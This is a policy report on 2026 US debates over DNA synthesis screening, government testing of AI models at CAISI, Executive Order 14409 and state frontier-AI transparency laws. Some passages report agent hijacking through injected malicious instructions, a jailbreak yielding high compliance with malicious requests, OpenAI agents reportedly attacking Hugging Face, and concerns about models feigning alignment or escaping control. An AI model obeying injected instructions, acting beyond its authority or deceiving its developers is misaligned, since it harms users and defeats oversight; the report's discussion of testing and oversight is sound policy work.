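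| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act | Nobody | No checks | None | Passed the House in July 2026 |

### Honest companies and dangerous customers

ARI published the report by Hovde and colleagues the day before Cotton introduced his bill. People from both camps wrote the report together, as they did with Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal on transparency, although Franz speaks for herself and not for AEI.

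Franz (2026) gave her own version three weeks later in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, arguing that companies that screen well bear costs their careless competitors avoid. American companies hold about 55 percent of the world market, and the largest of them already screen. If the law required every seller to screen, careful companies would stop losing orders to careless ones, and Chinese companies would have to meet American standards or give up their American customers. Only one Chinese supplier had attested to the earlier federal framework, according to Hovde and colleagues. Unlike the chip bills, this rule would keep the market open to any Chinese company that met the standards, so free traders may find it easier to accept.

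ARI's announcement gave more weight to AI. In *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, Rocco quoted ARI's president, Brad Carson, who warned that almost no binding federal standard would stop someone from designing a deadly pathogen "with help from AI" and ordering the DNA online. NTI endorsed the bill as a way to build security into a growing biotechnology industry and tidy up federal oversight, and didn't mention AI.

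Franz and ARI emphasize different things, but their premises overlap heavily. Franz also worried that AI could help people design dangerous sequences that existing software would miss. ARI also wanted to protect American companies from careless competitors, and put its name to a report saying so. Both expect the harm to come from someone with bad intentions who orders DNA from a company that doesn't screen orders and builds a pathogen with it. This threat model is more specific than what the two camps offered for chips.

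Their economic argument has a weak point, though. Hovde and colleagues claim that a mandate would be a small burden because screening is cheap, but also that companies which screen need protection from those that don't. If screening cost almost nothing, skipping it would give a competitor little advantage. Both claims can be true only if the software is cheap and the rest of the screening process isn't. That is probably the case, since the report mentions the cost of skilled reviewers, and Gammack describes delayed orders and lost revenue. The burden on companies that don't yet screen would then be larger than the report implies.

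The June letter avoids most of these questions. FAI and IFP organized it, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Its text, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), states that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", and the signers do hold differing views. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who has written skeptically about claims for AI, signed alongside Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Alex Tabarrok, an economist at the free-market Mercatus Center, signed, as did Abigail Ball of American Compass, whose economic nationalism he probably does not share. NTI's chief executive, Christine Wormuth, also signed.

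Dean Ball also signed for FAI. Nobody signed from ARI, the Future of Life Institute or Encode, although ARI had already endorsed S. 3741. The organizers may not have asked those groups. Signing the letter required agreement about DNA but not about AI, so it is strong evidence that the signers would support another rule on DNA companies but weak evidence that they would support one on AI developers.

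The letter also encourages states to consider their own screening requirements, based on federal and industry guidelines. FAI had called it reasonable for the federal government to use AI funding as leverage against heavy state regulation of AI, but its opposition to state rules evidently doesn't extend to every technology.

### How much AI helps a novice

The letter called the evidence on present-day AI and biosecurity "genuinely mixed". AI systems now beat virologists with doctorates on questions about difficult laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. But carrying out a procedure is harder than answering questions about it. Cells die, samples get contaminated, and a beginner may not notice for days.

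A randomized trial published in 2026 tested whether AI helps novices with the physical work of virology. Some of the 153 participants had access to AI models, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group.

The result is less reassuring than the percentages suggest, because only four of 77 people in the AI group and five of 76 in the other group finished. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. Using a standard calculation, we can't rule out that AI nearly tripled the completion rate or that it cut the rate by about three quarters.

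The trial also used models from mid-2025. Newer models are considerably more capable, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. Because the participants were novices, the trial couldn't measure how much AI helps trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and may need help with only one step. Hovde and colleagues cite an estimate by MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt that about 30,000 people can already assemble a pandemic-capable virus from scratch. If that is roughly right, the case for screening doesn't depend on evidence about beginners.

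A rough calculation suggests that the case for screening depends little on AI. Hovde and colleagues value the American DNA synthesis market at $1.6 billion in 2024. If screening costs 2 percent of that, or $32 million a year, and a pandemic costs the country $3 trillion, screening would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of a pandemic by about one in 94,000. The 2 percent is a guess, and nobody can measure a change in risk that small. Still, people could believe that screening lowers the risk by that much whether they think AI adds a lot to the danger or nothing at all. A British analysis that Hovde and colleagues cite found £3.50 in benefits for each £1 spent, but it must also rest on guesses about how often attacks would happen and how many screening would stop.

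AI also changes what screening software has to catch. Most programs look for similarity to known threats, which works less well when AI can design sequences unlike anything in nature. Franz describes a study led by Microsoft in which AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins got past the software that DNA companies used. After the developers improved the software, it missed about 3 percent of the problematic sequences in later tests. It is encouraging that the industry fixed much of the problem quickly once someone found it. Such quick change also means that a legal standard written around today's software would soon be out of date.

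### Objections to a mandate

Some policymakers worry that established DNA companies want regulation because it would keep out new ones. Economists call this regulatory capture, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists it among the risks for screening policy. The suspicion is reasonable because several companies have asked Congress for rules that would bind their competitors.

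Hovde and colleagues reply that four large companies dominate bulk orders but compete fiercely. Dozens of smaller companies make long or complicated sequences, for which screening is a small part of the cost. Many of these smaller firms work closely with each customer, so they already know who their customers are. Free software also lowers the cost of entering the market.

These answers are convincing for software but weaker for audits, reviewers and paperwork, which cost a small company nearly as much as a big one. The report predicts that screening will be better value in the United States than in Britain because larger companies can spread fixed costs over more orders. Critics of regulatory capture are concerned about this same advantage. The report supports lighter paperwork for startups, but S. 3741 doesn't guarantee it. The bill offers companies technical help and lets the Commerce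 Department decide whether to treat small firms differently.

Another objection concerns federal power. Fleetwood complained in the blog post *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens* that the government would gain permanent control over the sequences needed to make a virus and to develop treatments for it. The bill is milder than that. Ordering a sequence on Commerce's list triggers scrutiny, but a vaccine laboratory could still buy it. However, Commerce would decide what goes on the list and could add sequences quickly, so researchers could face new delays at short notice.

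Fleetwood doesn't speak for a market-oriented think tank. Nobody from R Street, the Heritage Foundation, Cato or Americans for Prosperity signed the June letter, but that alone doesn't mean they oppose mandatory screening. Hovde and colleagues attribute the capture argument only to unnamed policymakers. The clearest deregulatory alternative was the House bill, which relied on voluntary standards. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the Science Committee, defended it on the floor as protecting both American leadership in the life sciences and "the security of the American people", according to the Congressional Record. Cotton and Franz give the same two reasons for a mandate, so the disagreement on the right is about whether voluntary standards work. After 17 years of the industry's own consortium, 20 percent of orders are still unscreened, which is evidence that such standards work only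 in part.

### Gaps in the bill

S. 3741 is weaker than the November policy in some respects. It would make sellers of benchtop machines screen and verify their buyers, but unlike the policy, it sets no clear rule for what a buyer then makes with the machine. The June letter asked for compulsory recordkeeping so that investigators could trace a pathogen to its source. The policy requires eight years of records, while the bill does not explicitly require any, though auditors would need some.

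The bill would have NIST research and build prototypes of software that predicts what a DNA sequence does, but it wouldn't require any company to use the results. Commerce would have to update its rules every two years and could add such a requirement once the software works. This is better than writing an unproven method into law, provided Commerce keeps to the schedule. The White House's 15-month delay with its own policy suggests it might not.

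Funding is a problem for both the November policy and S. 3741. Drew Endy of Stanford told *Science* that the policy's move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but he doubted that NIST would get the funds for so much work in so little time (reported in Chinese in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). S. 3741 would give NIST similar duties but authorizes no money for them. The House's voluntary bill does authorize some, so the two bills could complement each other.

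Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins raised broader doubts in the same interviews. She noted that the policy applies only in the United States, covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in use, and doesn't address other ways of making a dangerous pathogen. She considered screening necessary but wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks. The sponsors of S. 3741 seem to agree that screening isn't enough, since the bill calls it a "stopgap" until the government has a comprehensive strategy. Hopkins is more hopeful about foreign suppliers, which it expects to adopt screening to keep their access to American customers.

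California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar rules within the state, and Gammack worries that differing state rules would be hard to administer. But S. 3741 would replace only voluntary federal guidelines and has no clause displacing state laws, so companies could still face more than one set of requirements if it passed.

### The bill at the end of 2026

The bill was widely endorsed but made little progress. A congressional commission on biotechnology backed it, as NSCEB (2026) reported, and NTI noted that major American DNA companies supported legislation covering the whole market. Yet the only Senate action listed on AIP's tracking page, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), is the bill's introduction in January. The text still refers to a nonexistent grace-period clause, (a)(5)(C), an error that committees usually correct.

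A second bill, H.R. 10197, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on August 31, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither bill had become law by mid-November. NTI wanted the sponsors to merge the two into one bill that also covers resellers and sales to foreign customers, and aimed for passage early in the next Congress. That Congress begins in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then.

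## Government capacity to test AI models

Members of both camps have asked Congress to pay for government testing of AI models, so that officials don't have to rely on developers' tests of their own models. Testers have to run a model to see what it can do, because they have no equivalent of the list of dangerous sequences that DNA companies use to check orders. The government's testers work at CAISI, which had a budget of $10 million in fiscal 2026 and lost two directors that year.

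### From safety institute to CAISI

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023. The institute had no power to require developers to submit models for testing. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements didn't provide for making test results public and didn't cover other frontier developers.

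The institute's director left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. Later that month Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, including staff at the institute. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety". He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

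The center's new tasks were more like its old ones than that statement suggests. Lutnick told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that might threaten national security, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry. He also told it to look for back doors in foreign models. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reported in January 2026 that Jay Obernolte, the House Republican who has done most to make the center permanent, said it had "many of the same functions" under both presidents.

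CAISI's priorities did change. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list does not include loss of control, although tests of whether an AI agent stays within its instructions could fall under secure deployment.

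In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### What CAISI can test without permission

CAISI still needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased American model. In 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions.

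CAISI can test Chinese open-weight models without anyone's consent, because anyone can download them. In 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In one test, the evaluators gave AI agents ordinary tasks along with malicious instructions designed to divert them. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents running the American frontier models. Some sent phishing emails or ran malware in the simulated environment used for the test.

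The evaluators also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safety training. With the jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

These differences are large, but the first is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. A model could be 12 times as easy to hijack because attacks succeed 12 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, or 60 percent instead of 5, and a company choosing a model would care which. The second result depends on the jailbreak used, since a different jailbreak might work better on American models. The comparison was still useful to anyone deciding whether to run DeepSeek's models, and it suited an administration that wanted the world to buy American AI.

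CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. NIST also lists an agreement under which CAISI will support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI. A developer could lose a federal sale because of a bad result, even though CAISI has no power to stop a release.

CAISI then stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Voluntary tests can still help a developer fix a model privately, but without publication neither camp can tell whether the tests are any good.

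### A staff for $10 million

CAISI received $10 million a year in fiscal years 2024 through 2026. The British government spends about eight times as much on its equivalent body. If an employee costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overhead, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July 2026 that technical experts could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted enough money to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty".

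CAISI has also had trouble keeping leaders. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and since then NIST's director has run the center as well.

That autumn, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press reported that some critics feared the White House would alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry, while others hoped the move would bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, because a president who relies on the testers has more reason to fund them and can more easily pressure them.

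### Who signed the letters

Coalitions asked Congress to support this work in four letters. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) helped lead the first, an April 2024 letter signed by more than 80 organizations. That October, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked congressional leaders to give the Safety Institute a basis in law before the session ended (ITI and ARI, 2024). ARI (2025) and allied groups sought more money for NIST during the cuts, and ARI (2026) joined another coalition in asking for an increase the following year.

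| Letter | Request | Market-oriented signers | Safety-oriented signers include |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $48 million for NIST's AI work | Institute for Progress (IFP), Center for Data Innovation | ARI, Center for AI Safety, Future of Life Institute |
| October 2024 | A law authorizing the AI Safety Institute | IFP, Center for Data Innovation | ARI, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode |
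| May 2025 | An extra $47.7 million for NIST's AI research, standards and testing | Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) | ARI, Future of Life Institute, Encode |
| April 2026 | More than the current $55 million for NIST's AI work, including CAISI's $10 million | IFP | ARI, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, The Alliance for Secure AI |

The overlap is narrow. IFP and FAI both want a capable state, so their support is unsurprising. Nobody signed any of the four for the Cato Institute, the R Street Institute, the American Enterprise Institute, Americans for Prosperity or the Abundance Institute. Inclusive Abundance Action, which signed the last three, is a different organization from the Abundance Institute. Americans for Prosperity and the Abundance Institute did sign a January 2026 letter in favor of temporarily displacing state AI laws (Americans for Prosperity, 2026). Missing signatures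 are weak evidence of opposition. IFP and FAI never appear on the same list, though both have supported CAISI's work elsewhere.

Signing the October 2024 letter carried little risk, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among its more than 60 signatories and it promised both American leadership and testing before release. Congress passed neither of the two bills the letter recommended.

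Supporting the institute was harder in early 2025, when the new administration was cutting NIST. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025) called the planned layoffs an "alarming threat" on the day the news broke. In March NIST fired 73 probationary staff. Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025) reported that ARI and the Center for Data Innovation then joined tech trade groups in warning Lutnick that cuts would weaken the American AI industry. They reminded him that Trump had started NIST's AI work in his first term.

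The president's budget request did not mention NIST's AI work, but in May FAI joined the Future of Life Institute in signing a request for nearly $48 million more. This is the best evidence that market-oriented groups could keep supporting government AI testing even when a friendly White House is indifferent to it.

It is less clear from the letters why each group wants the testing. In 2025 the signers said the money would help prevent misuse by people who threaten public safety and national security. A year later they dropped that sentence and wrote about keeping "the United States' edge" and carrying out the AI Action Plan, although they still mentioned protecting the public from harm. Both letters went to Republican appropriators, so the change may only reflect what the signers thought would appeal to them.

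### The $100 million plan

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would write CAISI into law and authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That would give CAISI slightly more money than its British counterpart. CAISI would develop voluntary standards, evaluate AI systems and monitor the technology's progress.

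ARI wanted CAISI written into law, and in February it had supported a Senate bill to do that, the Future of AI Innovation Act, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. But the House draft would also preempt some state AI laws, which ARI's president, Brad Carson, called "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk.

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills so that a separate committee could handle each subject. This let members vote for CAISI without voting for preemption. The House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 on June 25 to approve the CAISI bill, H.R. 9363, according to the law firm Mintz's newsletter *AI* (2026).

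The committee's bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in total, down from $300 million over three years in the draft. Obernolte called the new figure "insufficient" and proposed restoring the draft's $100 million a year, then withdrew his amendment. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, favored more than $20 million but didn't want the amount to endanger the bill.

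Even the $20 million isn't guaranteed, because an authorization only sets a maximum, and appropriators decide separately how much to provide. The bill would still make it harder for a future administration to abolish the center. It would also rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The case for more funding grew stronger in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a hearing the next day, Obernolte cited "the loss of control at OpenAI" as a reason to fund CAISI, and Kratsios agreed that it needed more resources. In January Kratsios had wanted the center to concentrate on technical standards, but at the hearing he also emphasized testing models. Obernolte, a Republican sponsor, was using a safety group's central worry to argue for a budget increase, which is closer to a shared view of the threat than anything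 in the four letters.

None of the Science Committee's bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. If the combined bill also brought back preemption, ARI would again have to weigh provisions it wanted against preemption, which it opposed.

### Executive Order 14409

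Trump took a different approach to testing in Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, two days before the House draft came out. He had postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns about American competitiveness. The final version cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

The White House gave agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials.

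Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a few banks and utilities on October 1 and to the public in November. The benchmarks are secret, so the developer may not be able to tell whether the model is above the threshold, but it can ask the government. If the NSA director says it is, the developer can give the government access in early September, up to 30 days before the banks get the model. The developer and the government can also choose together which companies get early access, so that those companies can fix their software before criminals have a similar tool. The developer may decline any of this, and the order says that nothing in its section on testing authorizes a mandatory license or approval.

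By early August officials had settled the details of the tests. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that a White House official wouldn't immediately explain what the tests measured or how the government would report the results.

The order strengthens the government's capacity to measure the danger of hacking, but its benchmarks do not cover biological weapons, the other danger that both ARI and FAI named when they argued for testing. It also puts the NSA in charge of the key decision, while NIST, CAISI's parent, is only one of several bodies to consult. The Congressional Research Service warned that the framework would leave gaps if major developers refused to take part or if 30 days proved too short, and that the order relied on existing funds.

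The arrangement is voluntary under the order, but developers may still feel pressure to cooperate early because the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities.

### From testing to permission

The populist group Humans First had asked for much more in May. More than 60 Trump allies, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed its letter calling for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before release, Axios' *Scoop* reported. They warned that such systems could help design bioweapons or break into critical infrastructure, and that companies couldn't be trusted to police themselves.

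The people The Decoder lists are mostly populists, pastors and social conservatives, along with Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI. None is from a deregulatory think tank. The Alliance had signed the CAISI funding letter with IFP a month earlier, so it was backing government testing alongside market-oriented allies and government approval alongside populists.

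Testing and approval are easy to confuse because the same laboratory could do both. CAISI might find, for example, that an unreleased model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. Under the current agreements, it could tell the developer, which would decide what to do. If testing were compulsory but approval were not, the developer would have to submit the model for testing but could still release it. Under the Humans First proposal, the government could block the release.

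The letter compared frontier AI to aircraft, whose designs need federal certification before they can carry passengers. American carmakers, by contrast, certify for themselves that a new car meets federal standards, and the government crash-tests some cars and publishes the results. A market-oriented group could accept something like the system for cars, though it might object to compulsory standards. CAISI has less power than the regulators of aircraft or cars because its standards are voluntary.

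Approval conflicts with the permissionless innovation that R Street defends. Officials have a reason to be slow, because they will be blamed if a model they clear later causes a disaster, while hardly anyone will notice the benefits lost when they delay a harmless one. Supporters can answer that developers in a commercial race have a reason to rush, and that a test result is of little use if only the company with the most to lose from a delay can act on it. This answer will be more persuasive to someone who expects catastrophic harm than to someone who mainly expects ordinary misuse.

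The White House sided with the market-oriented groups on this point. According to Axios, even administration officials who supported testing had backed away from approval. FAI objects to laboratories withholding information from the government, a position that goes beyond voluntary testing but stops short of a power to block releases. Safety groups also differ over the next step. The Future of Life Institute wants more than a voluntary framework, while ARI, in its joint letters on NIST, asks only for the capacity to test.

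Concern about secrecy crosses the division between the camps. FAI's Dean Ball has warned that classified testing concentrates power. Under the June order, officials can apply a secret threshold and help choose which companies get a powerful model first. A rival left off the list would have trouble showing that the choice was unfair. In October, a Federation of American Scientists memo called for independent assessment and public criteria for choosing those companies.

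Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a civil liberties organization, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favors executive discretion and secrecy over consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Safety groups also have reason to object, because the public can't respond to a danger known only to the NSA and the developer. The government could partly address this objection by publishing its general testing method and whether a model crossed the threshold, while keeping the details of any attack secret.

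In November 2026 New York started its own testing program at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists and computing power from a state-backed project. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly, so they won't have access to unreleased models.

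## Transparency and whistleblower rules for frontier developers

The state laws on what AI companies must disclose grew out of SB 1047, a failed California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), the bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols before training, install a way to shut a model down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee compliance.

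Several of the largest developers opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed that the problem was urgent, but wanted rules that were based on evidence and could change with the technology.

In October 2024, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo published a joint article in Time, which the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) republished the next day. Ball, then a research fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center, had opposed SB 1047, while Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, had supported it. They still disagreed about the bill but had found four things they both wanted.

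### What Ball and Kokotajlo proposed

Under their first proposal, a company would tell the public when it first saw a major new capability in a model, as measured by its own safety plan. Suppose the plan sets a threshold for models that can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen, and a model crosses it in March. The company would announce this in March, even if it planned to release the model in September or not at all. It wouldn't have to explain how it built the model, and the government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company.

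Companies would also publish the goals and principles they train models to follow. Users could then tell whether strange behavior was a fault or something the developer intended. In *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast about the proposals, Kokotajlo explained that OpenAI ranks its own instructions above app developers' instructions, and app developers' instructions above users'. He also worried about a future in which everyone relies on highly capable AI that follows instructions its users can't see.

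The third document would be a safety case, a company's explanation of why its model won't cause a catastrophe. No regulator would have to approve it, and the company could remove trade secrets. Kokotajlo thought a paragraph would be enough for GPT-4, because the model was too weak to take over anything. For a much stronger model, he wanted many pages of experiments, including evidence that the model wasn't pretending to share its developers' goals. He had often argued about this with colleagues in OpenAI's cafeteria, and he wanted outside scientists to be able to join the discussion.

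Finally, employees would get legal protection for reporting extreme risks or violations of the law, with SB 1047's whistleblower clauses as a starting point. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, even though he risked losing equity worth millions of dollars. OpenAI changed its policy after a public outcry, and he kept the equity.

One reason both men gave was their fear that a few people could gain control of extremely powerful AI while everyone else knew almost nothing about it. But Ball doubted that anyone could write good detailed rules for the next few years, and preferred to let companies largely govern themselves. He thought better public information would improve the incentives of companies, their employees and lawmakers. His proposal had no government audits, so it relied on whistleblowers to reveal when a company ignored its own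 safety plan.

Kokotajlo wanted the government to take some decisions away from the companies because he thought competition would lead even well-meaning executives to underestimate risks. He and Ball both feared secrecy, but Kokotajlo expected and hoped that their transparency proposals would lead to "more competent weighty regulations" later, which Ball hoped to avoid.

### Why disclosure is easy to agree on

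Disclosure adds little work for developers because many of them already write the documents. In California's SB 53, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all did so consistently. A company can satisfy the law's reporting rule with the "system card" it would release with a new model anyway. The state's costs are also small. California's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year.

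A disclosure rule also does less damage if lawmakers misunderstand the technology. If they require a particular safety test that turns out to be useless, companies must keep running it until someone changes the law. A company that only has to disclose which tests it ran can switch to a better one.

Disclosure can also give lawmakers evidence for deciding whether to do more. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's approach as building that evidence without halting AI development. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma," in which lawmakers may entrench bad policies by acting early or leave the public unprotected by waiting.

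This argument for disclosure can appeal both to people who think the dangers are exaggerated and expect dull reports, and to people who fear catastrophe and expect alarming ones. The two groups can't both be right, so their agreement may not last once the evidence comes in.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection in June 2025. Wiener turned their recommendations into SB 53. The AI Safety Newsletter issue *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called the bill a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

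The law covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a general-purpose model. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H200 chips, running nonstop at their full 8-bit speed, would take about two months to do that many. Most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what they do if it could, how they use outside evaluators and how they protect unreleased weights. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. To count, the incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's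 control. With each new model, developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results.

SB 53 thus includes something like Ball and Kokotajlo's safety cases, though in less detail. It doesn't require developers to publish the goals they train models to follow. It also doesn't require them to announce a dangerous capability when it first appears, because the public report is due only when the company releases the model. If a company keeps a model for its own use, it sends periodic summaries of the risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public has no right to see them. A company could therefore use an exceptionally capable model for years with only a few officials knowing about it, which is very close to what Ball and Kokotajlo had wanted to prevent.

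Lawmakers had weakened the bill to reduce opposition. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), they dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed protection for contractors who report problems and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

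### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher bill. In September 2025, while it awaited the governor's signature, ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* reported that it would allow fines of up to $30 million for repeated offenses. The bill would also have required developers to report a potential risk of serious harm before anything had gone wrong. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law.

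Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which its House passed unanimously. It was the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. Mintz notes that developers must also pay fees to cover the cost of administering the law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue |
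| What they must publish | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework; report before each release |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, mainly for safety staff | None in the Act | Yes |
| Outside audits | No | No | Every year |
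| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million |
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of that revenue and Illinois's is 0.6 percent. The largest developers would hardly notice either penalty. They probably worry more about bad publicity or a court case that forces them to hand over documents.

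### Who supported the state laws

Safety groups strongly backed SB 53. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it, and supporters included the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Policy and Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Anthropic also supported it.

The official lists of opponents include trade associations such as TechNet, the Business Software Alliance and the California Chamber of Commerce. Several of them were willing to accept the bill with further amendments. None of the market-oriented think tanks, from Cato to FAI, is on either side's list. Ball came closest to supporting the law in practice. While at FAI, he joined the advisory group for the Carnegie report on how to implement it. He would have had little reason to help if he had thought SB 53 was a serious mistake, though advising on a law isn't the same as endorsing it.

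These groups' positions on the New York and Illinois laws in particular are harder to determine. Their clearest objection, which applies to all three state laws, is about who should regulate. Americans for Prosperity and the Abundance Institute favored temporarily displacing state AI laws, and the American Action Forum wanted one national framework. The R Street Institute was open to some safety steps in a federal bill that displaced state laws, so R Street, at least, may tolerate some of the laws' content if Congress enacts it.

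Newsom, by contrast, defended California's lead in AI policy, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", in his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Wiener said SB 53 would make a good national standard.

SB 53 makes some concessions to people who worry about a patchwork of rules. It prevents cities and counties from adopting their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. It also lets a company meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if the Office of Emergency Services approves one. Neither provision helps with differences between states. Once the New York and Illinois laws take effect, a developer that discovers a serious incident will have 15 days to tell California but only three to tell those two states. Companies can handle this easily enough by using the shortest deadline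 everywhere, but then the strictest state effectively decides the rule for the country, which free-market groups object to.

### Plans that promise little

A safety framework is useful only if it commits a company to something. The Assembly committee noted that SB 53 sets no specific standards for what companies disclose, and Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) found that the law met each of ten principles for governing AI only partially or vaguely.

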